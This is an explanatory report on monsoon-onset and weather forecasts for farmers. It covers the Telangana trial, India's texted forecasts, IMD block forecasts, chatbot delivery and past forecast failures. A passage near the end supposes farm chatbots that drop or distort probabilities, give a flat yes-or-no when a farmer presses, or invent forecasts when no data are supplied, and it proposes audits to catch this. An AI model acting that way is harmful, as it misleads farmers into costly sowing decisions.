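| Farm profit | −$401 | −$119 | −$65 |
| Savings minus debt | +$372 | +$59 | +$121 |

Optimistic farmers planted less land, while pessimistic farmers spent more and were more likely to plant a cash crop, such as cotton. The middle third hardly changed their planting. This suggests that farmers were responding to the information in the forecast, since everyone who got it received the same visits and attention.

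### Lower profits and higher savings

Farm profits fell by $401 among optimistic farmers, although this estimate is imprecise. The researchers argue that these farmers were still better off, because they did less unprofitable farming and turned to other work. In an earlier summary of the trial, Burlig and colleagues reported that these farmers' net savings rose by more than $560. *Long-range forecasts as climate adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024) gives the same figure and reports that debt halved.

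The 2025 paper estimates a gain of $372, which isn't statistically significant. The plausible range runs from a loss of about $120 to a gain of about $870. Almost all of the estimated gain is lower debt. These farmers owed about $449 less than the control group, while their savings were, if anything, slightly lower.

The timing of the final survey may also exaggerate the gain, because many farmers had not yet sold their crops when it took place late in the year. Farmers who had planted less had borrowed less, but they also had less grain or cotton left to sell. Net savings reflect the smaller loan but not the smaller harvest. The profit figure includes the whole harvest, valued at local prices, so it helps to read the two figures together.

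Other results were mixed. Optimistic farmers earned about $80 more from non-farm businesses (an imprecise estimate) but $114 less from working for others. They also scored slightly worse on a depression questionnaire, which the researchers attribute to the stress of learning bad news. Their score on an index of economic well-being rose by 0.14 standard deviations, mostly because they had more assets and livestock and less debt. Their spending on food barely changed.

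Across all the forecast villages, food spending per person was 7% higher and the index rose by 0.06 standard deviations. The food result is no longer significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested, and the researchers added the index after registering their plan. The evidence that the forecast changed planting is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made farmers better off.

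### A good forecast and a flooded field

Pessimistic farmers spent about $440 more on inputs but did not earn higher profits. Burlig and colleagues called this a puzzle in the 2024 slides. They had ruled out an inaccurate forecast as the explanation, but were still considering unreliable price data, a hot season and farmers not knowing how to use the information.

The 2025 paper's explanation is that floods in early July damaged many crops. Among the 46% of farmers who reported no losses from floods or storms, good news raised crop output by 57% and profit by about $500, though only the increase in output is statistically significant. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and it depends on farmers' own reports of damage, so the explanation is reasonable but not firmly established.

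Farmers who planted more after a correct onset forecast may have had more to lose when the flood came. An onset date doesn't indicate whether there will be floods in July, and a farmer can mistake "the rains will start on time" for "it will be a good season". Interviewers told farmers how often the onset date had been right, but not how often a season with a timely onset had gone well. One season's profits can't show whether planting more was a good decision, because nearby farmers had the same weather.

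### What insurance did instead

The insurance paid 3,700 rupees if the monsoon was 15–19 days late, 9,100 if it was 20–29 days late and 14,500 for longer delays. It gave farmers no new information about when the monsoon would start.

Optimistic farmers who were offered the forecast cut the land they planted by 22%. Those offered insurance increased it by about 30%, because they expected a good year and had some protection if they were wrong. Pessimistic farmers, who would have gained from planting more if they had known the rains were coming on time, did not respond to insurance. Insured households were also 18 percentage points more likely to take a farm loan.

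The insured villages were unlucky with storms, and their farmers reported more wind and rain damage than control farmers did. Their harvests and savings are therefore a poor measure of insurance's effects in general. The planting results are more reliable because farmers had made most of those decisions before the storms.

### Trust after one correct forecast

Farmers rated their trust in the forecast from 1 to 10 when they received it and again after the monsoon had arrived, and the ratings rose. The average rating afterwards was 7.1 among farmers whose crops suffered in the flood and 6.8 among the others. The researchers conclude that farmers understood that a flood doesn't make a forecast of the monsoon's onset wrong.

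Encouragingly, farmers did not blame the forecast for the flood, but only farmers who had received a correct forecast gave ratings. In the road-salting games, students trusted forecasts less as errors grew, and those who started with poor forecasts never fully regained their trust. The Telangana ratings can't show whether farmers would react the same way.

### What the trial can't show about wrong forecasts

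The Potsdam forecast has missed the onset by more than a week in about one year in four. A service that used it for four seasons would have about a 70% chance of at least one such miss. The trial covered one season, in which the forecast did not miss, so it gives no estimate of the losses when it does or of how many farmers would ignore the forecast the following year.

The planting results indicate how much money farmers could lose when a forecast is wrong. Good news led pessimistic farmers to spend about $440 more than control farmers, on top of an average of about $1,440. If the rains had come three weeks late, they would have already spent that extra money, often on cotton, which suffers more than rice from a late monsoon. Bad news that proved wrong would have cost optimistic farmers less visibly, through land left unplanted in a good year.

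Even the success in 2022 depends partly on the definition of onset. All of the researchers' 25 rain gauges recorded some rain in the forecast period. The insurance contract defined onset as 30 mm in five days, with no long dry spell soon afterwards. By that rule, the rains were late enough for a payout at 13 gauges. The researchers had made the rule generous so that more farmers would be paid. But a farmer who sowed after the first June showers would still have faced the dry spell. The forecast had predicted it, and that may have been the most useful part of the message.

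### The World Bank's "AI weather forecasting"

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* presents the trial as a success for AI, according to *India reaps AI gains but job risks loom* (2026), an article by the Indian news agency IANS. The article reports that an AI weather forecasting system led some Telangana farmers to raise their spending by as much as a third, while others had net savings of up to $560. An account on the website of EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, lists the same two districts that the trial covered and credits the state's agriculture department with the effort.

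The "AI" label doesn't fit the Potsdam method, which Stolbova, Surovyatkina and colleagues published in 2016. As Burlig and colleagues describe it, the method uses temperature and humidity in the months before the monsoon to identify "tipping points", conditions that signal a coming onset in a particular region. They call it a statistical method and don't mention machine learning. Unlike GraphCast or AIFS, it doesn't learn to predict the next state of the atmosphere. Some people call any statistical prediction AI, but by that looser definition forecasters have used AI for many decades.

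"Up to $560" is also misleading because $560 was the average for the optimistic third, not the most any farmer saved. The researchers had lowered the estimate before the World Bank published its report.

The mistake matters because the two kinds of forecast give farmers different amounts of notice. Farmers in the trial had about 40 days to rent land, take out a loan or choose a crop. According to the Innovation Commission, India's 2025 forecasts, which did come from AI models, were available up to four weeks ahead. Their advantage over the historical record shrank with lead time. With less notice, a farmer can still change the sowing date but may already have paid for seed and land. The Telangana results are therefore good evidence that farmers act on a credible onset forecast, but weaker evidence of how much they would gain from an AI one.

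### Forecasts for the next few days

Most of the other trials tested forecasts for shorter periods. In its 2025 review, the Innovation Commission, which promotes forecast services, counted six rigorous randomized trials, including the one in Telangana. It reported that farmers changed their behaviour in five of the trials and that the sixth found no change.

In Pakistan, Rudder and Viviano found that farmers were less likely to irrigate or spray pesticide when the forecast was for heavy rain. Farmers in Ghana who received text messages timed their planting and fertiliser for days with light rain in the forecast, and farmers in Benin reduced their labour costs and raised their yields. Timing decisions like these are smaller than choosing a crop, and farmers make them many times a season. A farmer who skips a day's irrigation because of a wrong forecast can water the next day, and can learn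 within weeks whether the forecasts are any good.

In the trial that found no change, Fafchamps and Minten studied farmers in Maharashtra who received up to a hundred text messages a month with weather forecasts, market prices and crop advice. The Commission suggests that farmers may have overlooked the weather among so many messages. Services that add forecasts to an existing stream of texts may face the same problem, but the trial can't show whether farmers would have used the forecasts if they had arrived alone.

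Other trials also combined forecasts with something else, so their results don't isolate the forecast's effect. Camacho and Conover sent Colombian farmers both forecasts and prices, and estimated that labour costs fell by $103 per farmer, though the estimate was very uncertain. In the Indian state of Odisha, a phone service giving weather-based farming advice raised profits by $4.50–13 per farmer on average, and by $30–47 in areas with too much rain. The larger gain in wet areas suggests that advice helps most in bad weather, so a trial in a mild season would probably underestimate its benefit.

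Patt, Suarez and Gwata used workshops in Zimbabwe to explain the government's forecast, so their results are evidence about the effect of explaining a forecast rather than of having access to one.

Information also spreads between farmers. In Pakistan, farmers without the forecasts changed their behaviour if enough of their peers had them. In Telangana, Burlig and colleagues found no effect on the beliefs of neighbours who did not receive forecasts, though their estimate was noisy. If neighbours share forecasts, a trial that compares farmers within the same village will underestimate the forecasts' effect, because the comparison group has heard them too.

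### When the forecasts are poor

Rosenzweig and Udry's work is the closest evidence on how farmers treat unreliable forecasts, because the forecasts they studied were often poor. India's Meteorological Department forecasts total monsoon rain each year. Over most of the country, the correlation between its forecasts and actual rainfall was only about 0.2, or even negative. A correlation of 0.2 means that the forecast accounts for about 4% of the variation in rainfall.

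The study compared the same farmers across years with different forecasts, without randomization. This removes lasting differences between farmers but not everything else that changes from year to year. Where the forecasts were more accurate, farmers invested more at planting time after a favourable forecast. The Innovation Commission concludes that farmers learn which forecasts are useful and respond to those.

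It is reassuring that farmers may come to ignore forecasts that have been poor for a long time, but less so for a new onset service, which they can judge only once a year.

### Trials with AI forecasts

The 2025 trial of voice calls in Odisha involved AI forecasts, but farmers in both groups could have received them through the national text messages. The comparison therefore measures the effect of adding a call rather than the value of the forecast itself.

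A national programme makes a cleaner trial harder because few farmers go without the forecast. A government could instead introduce a new service in randomly chosen districts first and survey farmers everywhere before and after each season. A trial lasting several years would probably include a season in which the forecast was wrong, and researchers could then compare the losses of farmers who received it with the losses of those who didn't.

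## Forecasts and advice that farmers now receive by text message and chatbot

Governments have begun sending AI forecasts to farmers before any trial has measured their value. In May 2025 India's agriculture ministry started texting weekly forecasts of monsoon onset to 38.8 million farmers in 13 states. The India Meteorological Department launched its own system in 2026, and farmers can also ask chatbots about the weather. In every case a person or program has to turn several probabilities into a sentence or two.

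### One message from five probabilities

The 2025 forecast gave five probabilities of onset for each 200 km square, one for each of the next four weeks and one for "later". The forecasting team met every Tuesday and Thursday to compare these figures with recent rainfall and physics-based forecasts, then reduced the five probabilities to a single period. According to *Earlier Forecasts* (2025), the project's public record, this was the two consecutive weeks with the highest combined probability, unless the first week or "later" alone exceeded 65%.

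This leaves out information that some farmers need. Take two districts with these invented forecasts:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First district | 5% | 30% | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| Second district | 25% | 30% | 30% | 10% | 5% |

Under the rule, both districts get the same message, a 60% chance that the rains start in the second or third week. But the chance that they start after the third week is 35% in the first district and 15% in the second. A cotton grower who would switch to a faster-maturing crop if that chance passed 25% should switch only in the first district, but can't tell from the message which case applies. Aitken and colleagues themselves advise forecasters not to remove information that might matter to a farmer. Five percentages in a text message would probably confuse more people than they helped, but a short addition such as "if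 not then, probably later" would give this grower much of the missing information.

The rule can also make a sharper forecast look weaker. If the first week has a 64% chance and the second 14%, the message gives 78% for the fortnight, but if the first week's chance rises to 66%, the message gives 66% for that week alone. The most likely fortnight may also have only a one-in-three chance, for example when the first week, the third week and "later" each have a third of the probability. A message that gave the dates without the chance would then point farmers to a period in which the rains probably wouldn't start.

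### How the ministry and PxD worded the chance

PxD, the non-profit that led the message design, compared several wordings with farmers. According to its annual report for 2025 (PxD, 2026), farmers preferred to see a phrase such as "high chance" beside the number, and they understood a percentage better when the message also gave it as a ratio, as in "20%, meaning 20 in 100". They also favoured short messages in familiar language, such as "continuous rainy season".

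Only the second finding is about understanding, since the other two are preferences and people are poor judges of which format they understand best. PxD doesn't say how large the improvement was. The results still agree with the recommendation from American research to put a number next to a verbal phrase, and they come from the kind of people who would receive the messages. The phrase "continuous rainy season" also addresses a problem raised in the focus groups, that farmers didn't count early showers as the monsoon.

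The ministry sent the messages in Hindi, Punjabi, Marathi, Odia and Bangla through m-Kisan, a text service it has run since 2013. *The rains are coming* (Marcou, 2026) gives the number of languages as 13, which is the number of states. The translated phrase for "high chance" may suggest 70% in one language and 90% in another.

Arvindkumar Haridas, who grows rice, wheat and mustard on two and a half acres, told PxD what he remembered of his message: "there will be continuous rainfall before 24th June in your area, with high chances". This translated recollection is weak evidence of the original wording, but better evidence of what a farmer remembers. He repeated a verbal probability and one date, but no percentage or first day of the period, if the message gave them. The first day matters because a farmer who remembers only "before 24 June" may mistake a shower in early June for the forecast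 rain.

### During the pause of May and June 2025

The date Haridas remembered, 24 June, fits the programme's calendar. The team issued forecasts on Tuesdays, and his message could have come from the forecast of 27 May, 3 June, 10 June or 17 June, between four weeks and one week ahead. Marcou writes that farmers received a correct forecast four weeks ahead, but the lead time differed from place to place, and the blend's advantage over the historical record was smallest at four weeks.

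The monsoon reached mainland India early, on 24 May, and then stalled. News of the early arrival led most people to expect early rain in their own area too, according to the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, which houses the forecasting team. Farmers in central India therefore needed the forecast most at the end of May. The forecast had no category for a pause, so it could show a stalled monsoon only as a low chance for the next week or two and a higher chance for the weeks after that.

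Weekly updates can make an earlier forecast look wrong, a side effect that the programme's developers don't discuss. Suppose the chances of onset in each of the next four weeks are 40, 30, 20 and 10%, so the message gives a 70% chance for the first fortnight. If the first week passes without onset and nothing else changes, the chances for the remaining weeks become 50, 33 and 17%. The next message then gives an 83% chance for a fortnight that ends a week later. The 70% forecast allowed for this, but a farmer who compares the two messages may think that the ministry has missed its date and postponed it. The ministry could easily add a sentence such as "the rains have not come yet, so we have updated the dates".

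The programme also started too late for some places. The team had prepared forecasts for 32 squares, but the monsoon had passed the southernmost four before the messages began. The other 28 squares received them, some only after their rains had started. Starting the messages earlier would help in years like 2025, when the rains reach the south early. Each square's forecast went to about 1.4 million farmers on average, or 38.8 million in total.

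The programme's best-known success story shows how a farmer can read more into a forecast than it contains. According to PxD (2025) and the Chicago institute, Parasnath Tiwari, from Madhya Pradesh, prepared his land earlier and switched to more profitable crops because the message convinced him that the season would be long enough. The forecast predicted only when the season would start. An early start makes a long season more likely, but the rains can also end early, and Tiwari had no forecast of when they would end. His choice worked out, and he said he would rely on such information in future.

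PxD, the Chicago institute and Marcou all quote Tiwari, and PxD and Marcou also quote Haridas. Both men received forecasts that proved right, and organisations that ran or supported the programme chose the quotations. The quotations help show how farmers interpret messages, but not how often messages help them.

### Who answered the phone surveys

The ministry's main evidence of an effect is that 31–52% of surveyed farmers said they had changed decisions such as land preparation or sowing time. The figure appears to come from phone surveys in PxD's register of experiments. Government call centres phoned farmers in Bihar and Madhya Pradesh, from samples of 4,050 and 7,275. All the farmers came from areas where the ministry had sent the forecasts, and PxD describes no comparison group in either state.

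Without a comparison group of farmers who received no message, nobody can tell how many recipients would have changed their plans anyway, because the monsoon's pause gave every farmer a reason to reconsider. If 45% of recipients say they changed something, and 30% of farmers without a message would have said the same, the forecast accounts for about 15 percentage points. If the second figure were also 45%, the forecast would account for none of the change, but the survey of recipients would still show 45%.

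In a 2024 pilot, the ministry texted 9.45 million farmers, mostly with the Meteorological Department's forecast of total rainfall for the season. About 850,000 in Telangana got a monsoon onset date from the Potsdam Institute's statistical method. The pilot used no AI weather model. PxD's *Scaling Insights* (2025) reports that 39% of 339 farmers surveyed afterwards had used the forecasts to decide when to plant and 30% to decide which crops to grow. These percentages are close to those from 2025, though the questions may have differed and most farmers in 2024 received only a seasonal total. Percentages of this size are therefore weak evidence of the quality of the AI forecasts.

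Other features of the 2025 survey probably raised the figure. The callers worked for the government that had sent the message and that also pays these farmers through a scheme called PM-Kisan, so some farmers may have said out of politeness that the message had helped. Farmers who remembered the text may also have been more willing to talk about it.

The meaning of the 31–52% range also depends on whether it covers everyone who answered or only those who remembered the message. If half of the respondents remembered it, 52% of that group is 26% of all respondents. Applying the range to all 38.8 million recipients would give 12 to 20 million farmers, but a survey in two states can't support that estimate.

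PM-Kisan pays farmers who own land, so a tenant without land, such as Ganesh Bhalekar in Marathwada, would be missing from its register and from a survey based on it, although tenants may have the most to lose from a failed sowing. Odisha also used the register of its own free phone service, Krushi Samruddhi.

### Comparison groups that the ministry has already allowed

The 2024 pilot had a stronger design than the much larger programme that followed it. According to PxD's *Weather Forecast Dissemination 2024*, the ministry left out 1,000 to 2,000 randomly chosen farmers in each district that received the rainfall forecast. In Telangana, a random draw decided whether 30% or 90% of the farmers in a sub-district would get the onset forecast. Comparing farmers who got no message in the two kinds of sub-district can show how far the information spreads by word of mouth, which an ordinary comparison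 of recipients and non-recipients would miss. PxD then surveyed about 23,000 farmers by phone and 2,500 in person. The source lists no results, and these forecasts weren't made by AI, but the pilot shows that a ministry can withhold a forecast from a few farmers even in a programme of this size.

The only randomized comparison in 2025 was the Odisha trial of voice calls, which ran from 22 May to 16 June and reached about 960,000 farmers. Harigaya registered the trial on 14 October, two months after the first round of surveys had begun. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing their outcomes after seeing the data, so registering at that stage is a weaker safeguard than registering beforehand. The researchers later moved the end date from December 2025 to June 2026, according to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists list randomized trials. PxD's register lists the study as completed,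 with no results.

Michael Kremer, a Nobel-winning economist at the University of Chicago, estimated in September 2025 that such forecasts probably earn farmers more than $100 for each dollar the government spends. He co-founded PxD and helps to direct the forecasting initiative. He made the estimate before the researchers had finished their surveys, so it can't be based on what farmers did that season. A ratio that high is possible because texts are so cheap. The Innovation Commission found gains of $5 to $141 per farmer in four of the five trials that put a money value on forecasts. At $5 per farmer, the programme would have to cost less than five cents per farmer to reach that ratio. If only one farmer in five gains that much, it would have to cost less than one cent. By comparison, PxD estimates that its long-running phone advice service in Odisha returns $12 to $19 for each dollar spent.

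### The Meteorological Department's block forecasts

Before 2026 the India Meteorological Department forecast the monsoon's arrival in Kerala and then tracked its progress north, without giving dates for particular districts, according to Informist's *IMD to issue granular forecast of southwest monsoon advancement in 15 states*. In May 2026 the department launched a system that combines physics-based models with AI. Every Wednesday it produces probabilistic forecasts of the monsoon's advance up to four weeks ahead for 3,196 blocks, the administrative units below a district, across 15 states and one union territory. Most of the blocks are in areas that depend on rain.

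Jitendra Singh, the minister of state for earth sciences, gave the model's error as "around four days" in Rediff's *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (2026). A farmer could easily take this to mean that the rains will come within four days of the forecast date, and sow or hire labour on that basis. But if four days is the average size of the error, and the errors follow a bell curve, about 42% of forecasts will be off by more than four days and about 16% by more than a week.

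A single error figure can't describe every lead time. In 2025 the average error of the AIFS dates was about three times as large at 16–30 days as in the first 15. If the department's model behaves similarly, the four-day figure overstates the error for next week and understates it for next month. It also describes the error in a single date, although the system produces probabilities. A farmer would learn more from "a 70% chance by 20 June" than from "20 June, give or take four days".

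Forecasts for blocks sound far more precise than forecasts for 200 km squares, and there are more than a hundred times as many blocks as there were squares in 2025. How much extra information the block forecasts carry depends on the data behind them. The gridded rainfall record that the Chicago team used draws on fewer than half as many gauges as there are blocks. Differences between neighbouring blocks' percentages may come from the statistical method rather than from any ability to predict how their weather will differ three weeks ahead.

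The two systems may also define the monsoon's arrival differently. Singh described the department's forecasts as predicting the monsoon's "progression". The 2025 messages predicted rain without a long dry spell afterward. If the block forecasts use the department's criteria for the monsoon's advance, a farmer could see the monsoon arrive on the forecast date, sow, and lose the seedlings to a dry spell that the forecast did not cover.

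The department sends its output to the agriculture ministry's application programming interfaces, through which other software can request the data, and to Agri Stack, the government's digital system for farm records. In 2025 the ministry sent one centrally tested wording in five languages, but any state, company or app that requests the data can write its own. One may show all the probabilities, while another shows only the most likely week.

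Nobody appears to have published a check of the 2026 block probabilities. A check would need the forecasts exactly as the department issued them each Wednesday, the rainfall that followed, and an updating baseline like the Chicago team's. That team planned to archive its own 2026 forecasts publicly, as it had in 2025, so that outsiders could score them. If the department did the same, researchers could compare the two systems over the same season. Some official forecasts were wrong in 2026, but a few failures can't show whether the probabilities were calibrated.

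### Telangana's WhatsApp messages

In Telangana, farmers can get the new forecasts on WhatsApp as text, voice notes and images in the local language, according to Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers*. The forecasts come from the model that the department developed with the Indian Institute of Tropical Meteorology and others.

Farmers who can't read can use voice notes, and unlike a phone call, a voice note can be replayed if a farmer misses the percentage. But presenting the same probability in three formats means that each can introduce its own errors. Some farmers may mistake a map whose darker colours mean a higher chance of onset for a map of heavier rain, an error that even professional forecasters have made. A voice note that leaves out the percentage to save time would give people who can't read a less informative forecast than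 their neighbours get.

WhatsApp also makes forwarding easy. Tiwari passed his 2025 forecast on to other farmers in his area, which is how a useful forecast ought to spread. But when a cousin 60 km away forwards a block forecast a week late, "a 70% chance this week" is wrong about both the place and the time. Every text, recording and image needs to name the block and give the dates in full.

The service may not reach everyone who would like a forecast. In PxD's 2024 survey, 49% of farmers were interested in getting forecasts by text message, 29% by phone call and 16% by WhatsApp. The farmers came from up to five states, and the ministry had found them through a text-message programme, which partly explains their preference for texts.

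### Services in Kenya and Nigeria

In Kenya, a digital advice service run by the Kenya Agricultural and Livestock Research Organization reaches more than five million farmers. PxD joined it in September 2025 together with TomorrowNow, which supplies weather information. Their plan covers feedback from farmers, experiments with the design of the service, systems for learning from data, and copying the results to other institutions. The plan doesn't specifically address how to express uncertainty, but the experiments would be well suited to testing this because the service is large enough to compare two wordings of the same forecast quickly.

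Nigeria's service is at an earlier stage. In October 2025 PxD began sending one or two voice calls a week in Hausa to about 10,000 farmers in eight northern states. The calls give advice on six crops. PxD is still discussing with the Nigeria Meteorological Agency and others whether to add weather forecasts and flood alerts. PxD planned to reach at least 100,000 farmers in the 2026 rainy season.

In the Nigerian pilot, farmers answered 74% of the calls and heard on average 84% of the message when they answered, so about 62% of the recorded material was heard. If the probability comes at the end of a recording, some farmers who answer will hang up before hearing it. A farmer who hears "the rains should start next week" and misses "but there is a 40% chance that they won't" has received a deterministic forecast. Voice messages should therefore give the probability first, or in the same sentence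 as the date.

In PxD's account of Ethiopia, two dairy farmers praise "AI", meaning artificial insemination, for their calves and their income from milk. Surveys of trust in AI forecasts, like the Met Office's, would need rewording before being used in such places.

### From the data feed to the spoken answer

A chatbot writes a new message for every question, so nobody can test the wording in advance as PxD did with the texts. India's agriculture ministry launched Bharat-VISTAAR, a platform that gives farmers AI-generated advice, on 17 February 2026. PxD, which has staff inside the ministry, helped set up its governance and ran quick tests with users. An older service, Kisan e-Mitra, is a voice chatbot that began by answering questions about PM-Kisan payments. Farmer.Chat, from the non-profit Digital Green, finds relevant passages in a library of farming material, and a language model uses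 them to write an answer.

The International Rice Research Institute launched PaddyMitra on WhatsApp in Odisha in September 2025. According to Gakhar, Bharti and Sahoo, farmers send a text or voice message and get immediate advice on fertiliser, weeds and weather. Before building the service, the institute used machine learning to find which features of a field matter most for the fertiliser dose. Even if the fertiliser advice is good, that does not show how the service handles a chance of rain.

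If a farmer asks one of these services by voice, "Should I sow this week?" and the forecast gives a 30% chance of a long dry spell, that probability passes through several steps before the farmer hears it and could be lost along the way.

When a farmer asks a chatbot a question aloud, the software turns the speech into text and decides what kind of question it is. If it classes a question about when to sow as a crop question, it may search only a crop manual, which might advise sowing after a certain amount of rain. The answer would sound tailored to the farmer but contain no forecast.

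If the software does look for a forecast, it needs the one for the farmer's block, and a misheard village name can bring up the wrong place. The feed also has to include probabilities. If it gives only "12 mm on Thursday", the software can't recover the chance of rain from it. The language model might still write that it "may" rain, but that wording would come from the way people usually write about weather, and it would appear whether rain was almost certain or very unlikely.

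Old data is another risk. In the earlier example, Wednesday's forecast gave a 40% chance of onset in the first week and 30% in the second. If a farmer asks seven dry days later and the service still has the old forecast, the language model may give a 30% chance for the week ahead. The correct figure is now 50%, because onset in the first week has been ruled out. A service can avoid this error by checking the date of each forecast, but one that reuses the previous day's answers to save money may still make it.

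Then the language model writes the answer. It generates text that is likely to follow the question and the data, and unless the designers add a check, nothing ensures that it repeats the number. It might turn a 30% chance of a dry spell into "a dry spell is unlikely", which would lead the dryland farmer of the worked example to sow, or into "better to wait", which would lead the irrigated farmer to hold off. Both are reasonable summaries of 30%, but each would harm one of the farmers.

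A language model could easily combine forecast probabilities in the wrong way if it receives them without labels. The chances that the monsoon starts in week two and in week three can be added, because it starts only once, but daily chances of rain can't be. If Monday and Tuesday each have a 30% chance of rain and the days are independent, the chance of rain on at least one of them is 51%, not 60%. The figure is usually lower, because rain on one day tends to make rain on the next more likely.

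A farmer may press a chatbot to say plainly whether it will stay dry. Someone who has worked in the village for years might refuse to answer yes or no, but a chatbot designed to be helpful may do so, and the farmer will remember that answer instead of the first one. The service then translates the text and reads it aloud, and an error in either step can change the number in the forecast.

Small error rates at each step of this path add up. If each of five steps kept the probability intact in 95% of conversations, and errors at different steps were independent, about 23% of farmers would receive an answer in which the probability was missing or wrong.

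A chatbot could nevertheless ask about circumstances that a forecaster can't see, which a text message can't do. It could ask whether the farmer has a pump and what the seed cost, then work out that farmer's own threshold for waiting. It could also answer "30% of what?", the question that confused people in the American and European surveys. To do this well, it has to report the original probability correctly and keep its advice separate from the forecast, so that the farmer can reject the advice and still use the forecast.

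A service can also have a person review the language model's output before it reaches the farmer. PxD built PaddyAI, an assistant that helps its own staff prepare personalised voice messages in local languages. An employee who sees "unlikely" in a draft can check it against the forecast before the message goes out. This is slower than a chatbot and brings back the staff costs that automatic answers avoid. A cheaper safeguard for a fully automatic service is a simple program that compares the draft with the data feed and rejects any answer missing the percentage, dates or block name. It would catch omissions but not a correct number attached to the wrong event, such as "a 30% chance of rain" in place of "a 30% chance of a dry spell".

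Research on how language models express uncertainty mostly examines how well a model can judge whether its own answers are right. In a weather forecast, the uncertainty is about the weather, and the model only has to repeat a probability that someone else has calculated. A model could be excellent at judging its own answers and still round a 30% chance down to "unlikely". It could also confuse the two kinds of uncertainty by saying "I'm not certain, but there is a 30% chance of a dry spell", which leaves the farmer unsure whether "not certain" refers to the chatbot's answer, the forecast or the weather.

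No one appears to have published an audit comparing the weather probabilities supplied to Kisan e-Mitra, Bharat-VISTAAR, Farmer.Chat or PaddyMitra with what farmers hear. A tester could easily run one by loading a copy of the service with a few hundred invented forecasts, asking about each in every language the service offers, and recording the spoken answers. Native speakers who hadn't seen the forecasts would write down the chance, dates and place they heard, and the tester would compare their notes with the originals. Asking "So will it stay dry or not?" after every answer would test whether the service still gives the probability when pressed for a yes or no. Some trials should leave the data feed empty to test whether the service invents a forecast, since language models can write convincing ones without data.

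## Case reports: confident forecasts that proved wrong

The Telangana trial covered only one season, and the forecast was right, so evidence about the harm from wrong forecasts comes mainly from case reports. Journalists, officials and researchers usually write these after a loss. They can show how a forecast leads to a loss, but without a comparison group they can't show how much of the loss the forecast caused. Nothing indicates that an AI weather model made the forecast in any of the four cases below.

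### Wells in the Yakima Valley, 1977

In early 1977, during a severe drought in the western United States, the federal Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the reservoirs in Washington State's Yakima Valley, forecast that the Yakima River would supply far less irrigation water that summer than farmers needed. Under western water law, holders of the oldest rights get their water first, so a shortage falls mostly on farmers with newer rights. Those farmers learned what share of their usual water to expect, but not the range of possible outcomes or their probabilities. Many drilled wells or took other expensive measures.

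The river turned out to have enough water for every farmer and livestock owner, regardless of their water rights. Many farmers joined a lawsuit claiming $20 million from the Bureau and the US government, but they dropped it because the government did not allow itself to be sued. The $20 million was not a measured loss, and some of the spending may have paid off later, because a well is still useful in the next drought.

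The Bureau based its forecast on a model of the river's flow that had never been used in a year like 1977. AI weather models are similarly weak at forecasting weather unlike any in their training data. Michael Glantz, who published a study of the case in 1982, suggested that one incorrect forecast may cancel out the value of several good ones.

A wrong forecast may damage trust for longer than it hurts a farmer's finances. Rayner, Lach and Ingram found that water managers in California, the Pacific Northwest and the Washington DC area were reluctant to use climate forecasts. The managers usually blamed "poor reliability", but they could seldom show that they knew how the forecasts had performed or say how reliable a forecast would have to be for them to use it. A few memorable failures may explain part of their distrust, since it didn't come from checking the record.

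### Credit and planting in Zimbabwe, 1997–98

In 1997 a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that shifts rainfall around the world, was developing. El Niño often brings drought to southern Africa, and the drought of 1991–92 had devastated crops across most of the region. According to Down To Earth's *Forecasting famine*, scientists had also found that Zimbabwe's maize harvest depended more on El Niño than on rainfall, so officials had good reason to worry.

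A regional forum of forecasters, working without an AI weather model, gave the January–March rains in Zimbabwe a 50% chance of being below normal, 35% near normal and 15% above normal. The press reported that the "mother of all El Niños" was coming and warned of catastrophic crop failures. The government gave milder advice, telling farmers to plant early and use drought-resistant seed, according to *Zimbabwe (17 November)*, a bulletin from FAO, the UN's food agency.

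Many subsistence farmers planted only a small part of their land, some by choice and others because banks had restricted credit. Rainfall was then near the normal range, and people accused the weather service of misleading them. But the forum had given near-normal rain a 35% chance. That is slightly above the historical rate of 33%, assuming the forum defined its three rainfall categories in the usual way, with each covering a third of past years.

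FAO's *Zimbabwe (11 February)* attributes the smaller planted area to both the late arrival of the rains and repeated drought warnings. Dry conditions had persisted in the southern half of the country, where some farmers were planting or replanting in January. The warnings may have helped farmers there who had held back seed.

The banks' response shows how a forecast can harm even a farmer who reads it correctly. Suppose a bank earns $200 on a loan to a small farmer if the rains are adequate and loses $300 if they are poor, so it breaks even when the chance of poor rains is 40%. It earns an average of $33 per loan at the historical chance of one in three, but it would lose an average of $50 at a forecast chance of 50%, so it stops lending. Suppose the farmer would use the loan to earn $1,500 in an adequate season and would lose $500 in a poor one. Planting would still earn the farmer an average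 of $500 at a 50% chance of poor rains, so the refusal costs the farmer ten times what it saves the bank.

If the bank charged $100 more in adequate seasons, it would break even, and the farmer would still gain $450 on average. A bank that stops lending whenever drought is forecast never considers this option.

In *Drought risk management in southern Africa*, Gibberd (1996) listed credit, seed and fertiliser services, as well as farmers, among the potential users of seasonal forecasts. Gibberd also argued that better management of grain reserves would alone justify investing in forecasts. Governments and banks can therefore benefit from a forecast in the same season that it leaves a farmer without a crop.

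Farmers also had less access to the forecast than lenders did. In surveys in Namibia, Tanzania and Zimbabwe, fewer than half of the small-scale farmers received the forecasts before the season, and fewer heard the updates during it. Some farmers may have first learned of the forecast when a lender refused them a loan because of it, which would have given them reason to think that seasonal forecasts served bankers rather than farmers.

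### Livestock sales in Australia, 2023–24

In September 2023 Australia's Bureau of Meteorology declared an El Niño. Its seasonal outlooks came from a physics-based climate model, not an AI weather model, and gave the chances of above- or below-average rain. Many farmers sold cattle and sheep in case their pasture failed. The summer that followed was wet in much of eastern Australia, and farmers who wanted to rebuild their herds had to buy animals back at higher prices. When farmers complained, the Bureau replied that its outlooks gave probabilities and that El Niño makes dry weather more likely but does not guarantee it.

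The Bureau's defence is correct but incomplete, because the declaration was a yes-or-no statement about the state of the Pacific, and many people heard only that part of the forecast. El Niño also affects Australian rainfall more strongly in winter and spring than in summer. Early spring was very dry, so some farmers were probably responding to bare paddocks as much as to the declaration, and it is hard to say how many animals they would have sold without it.

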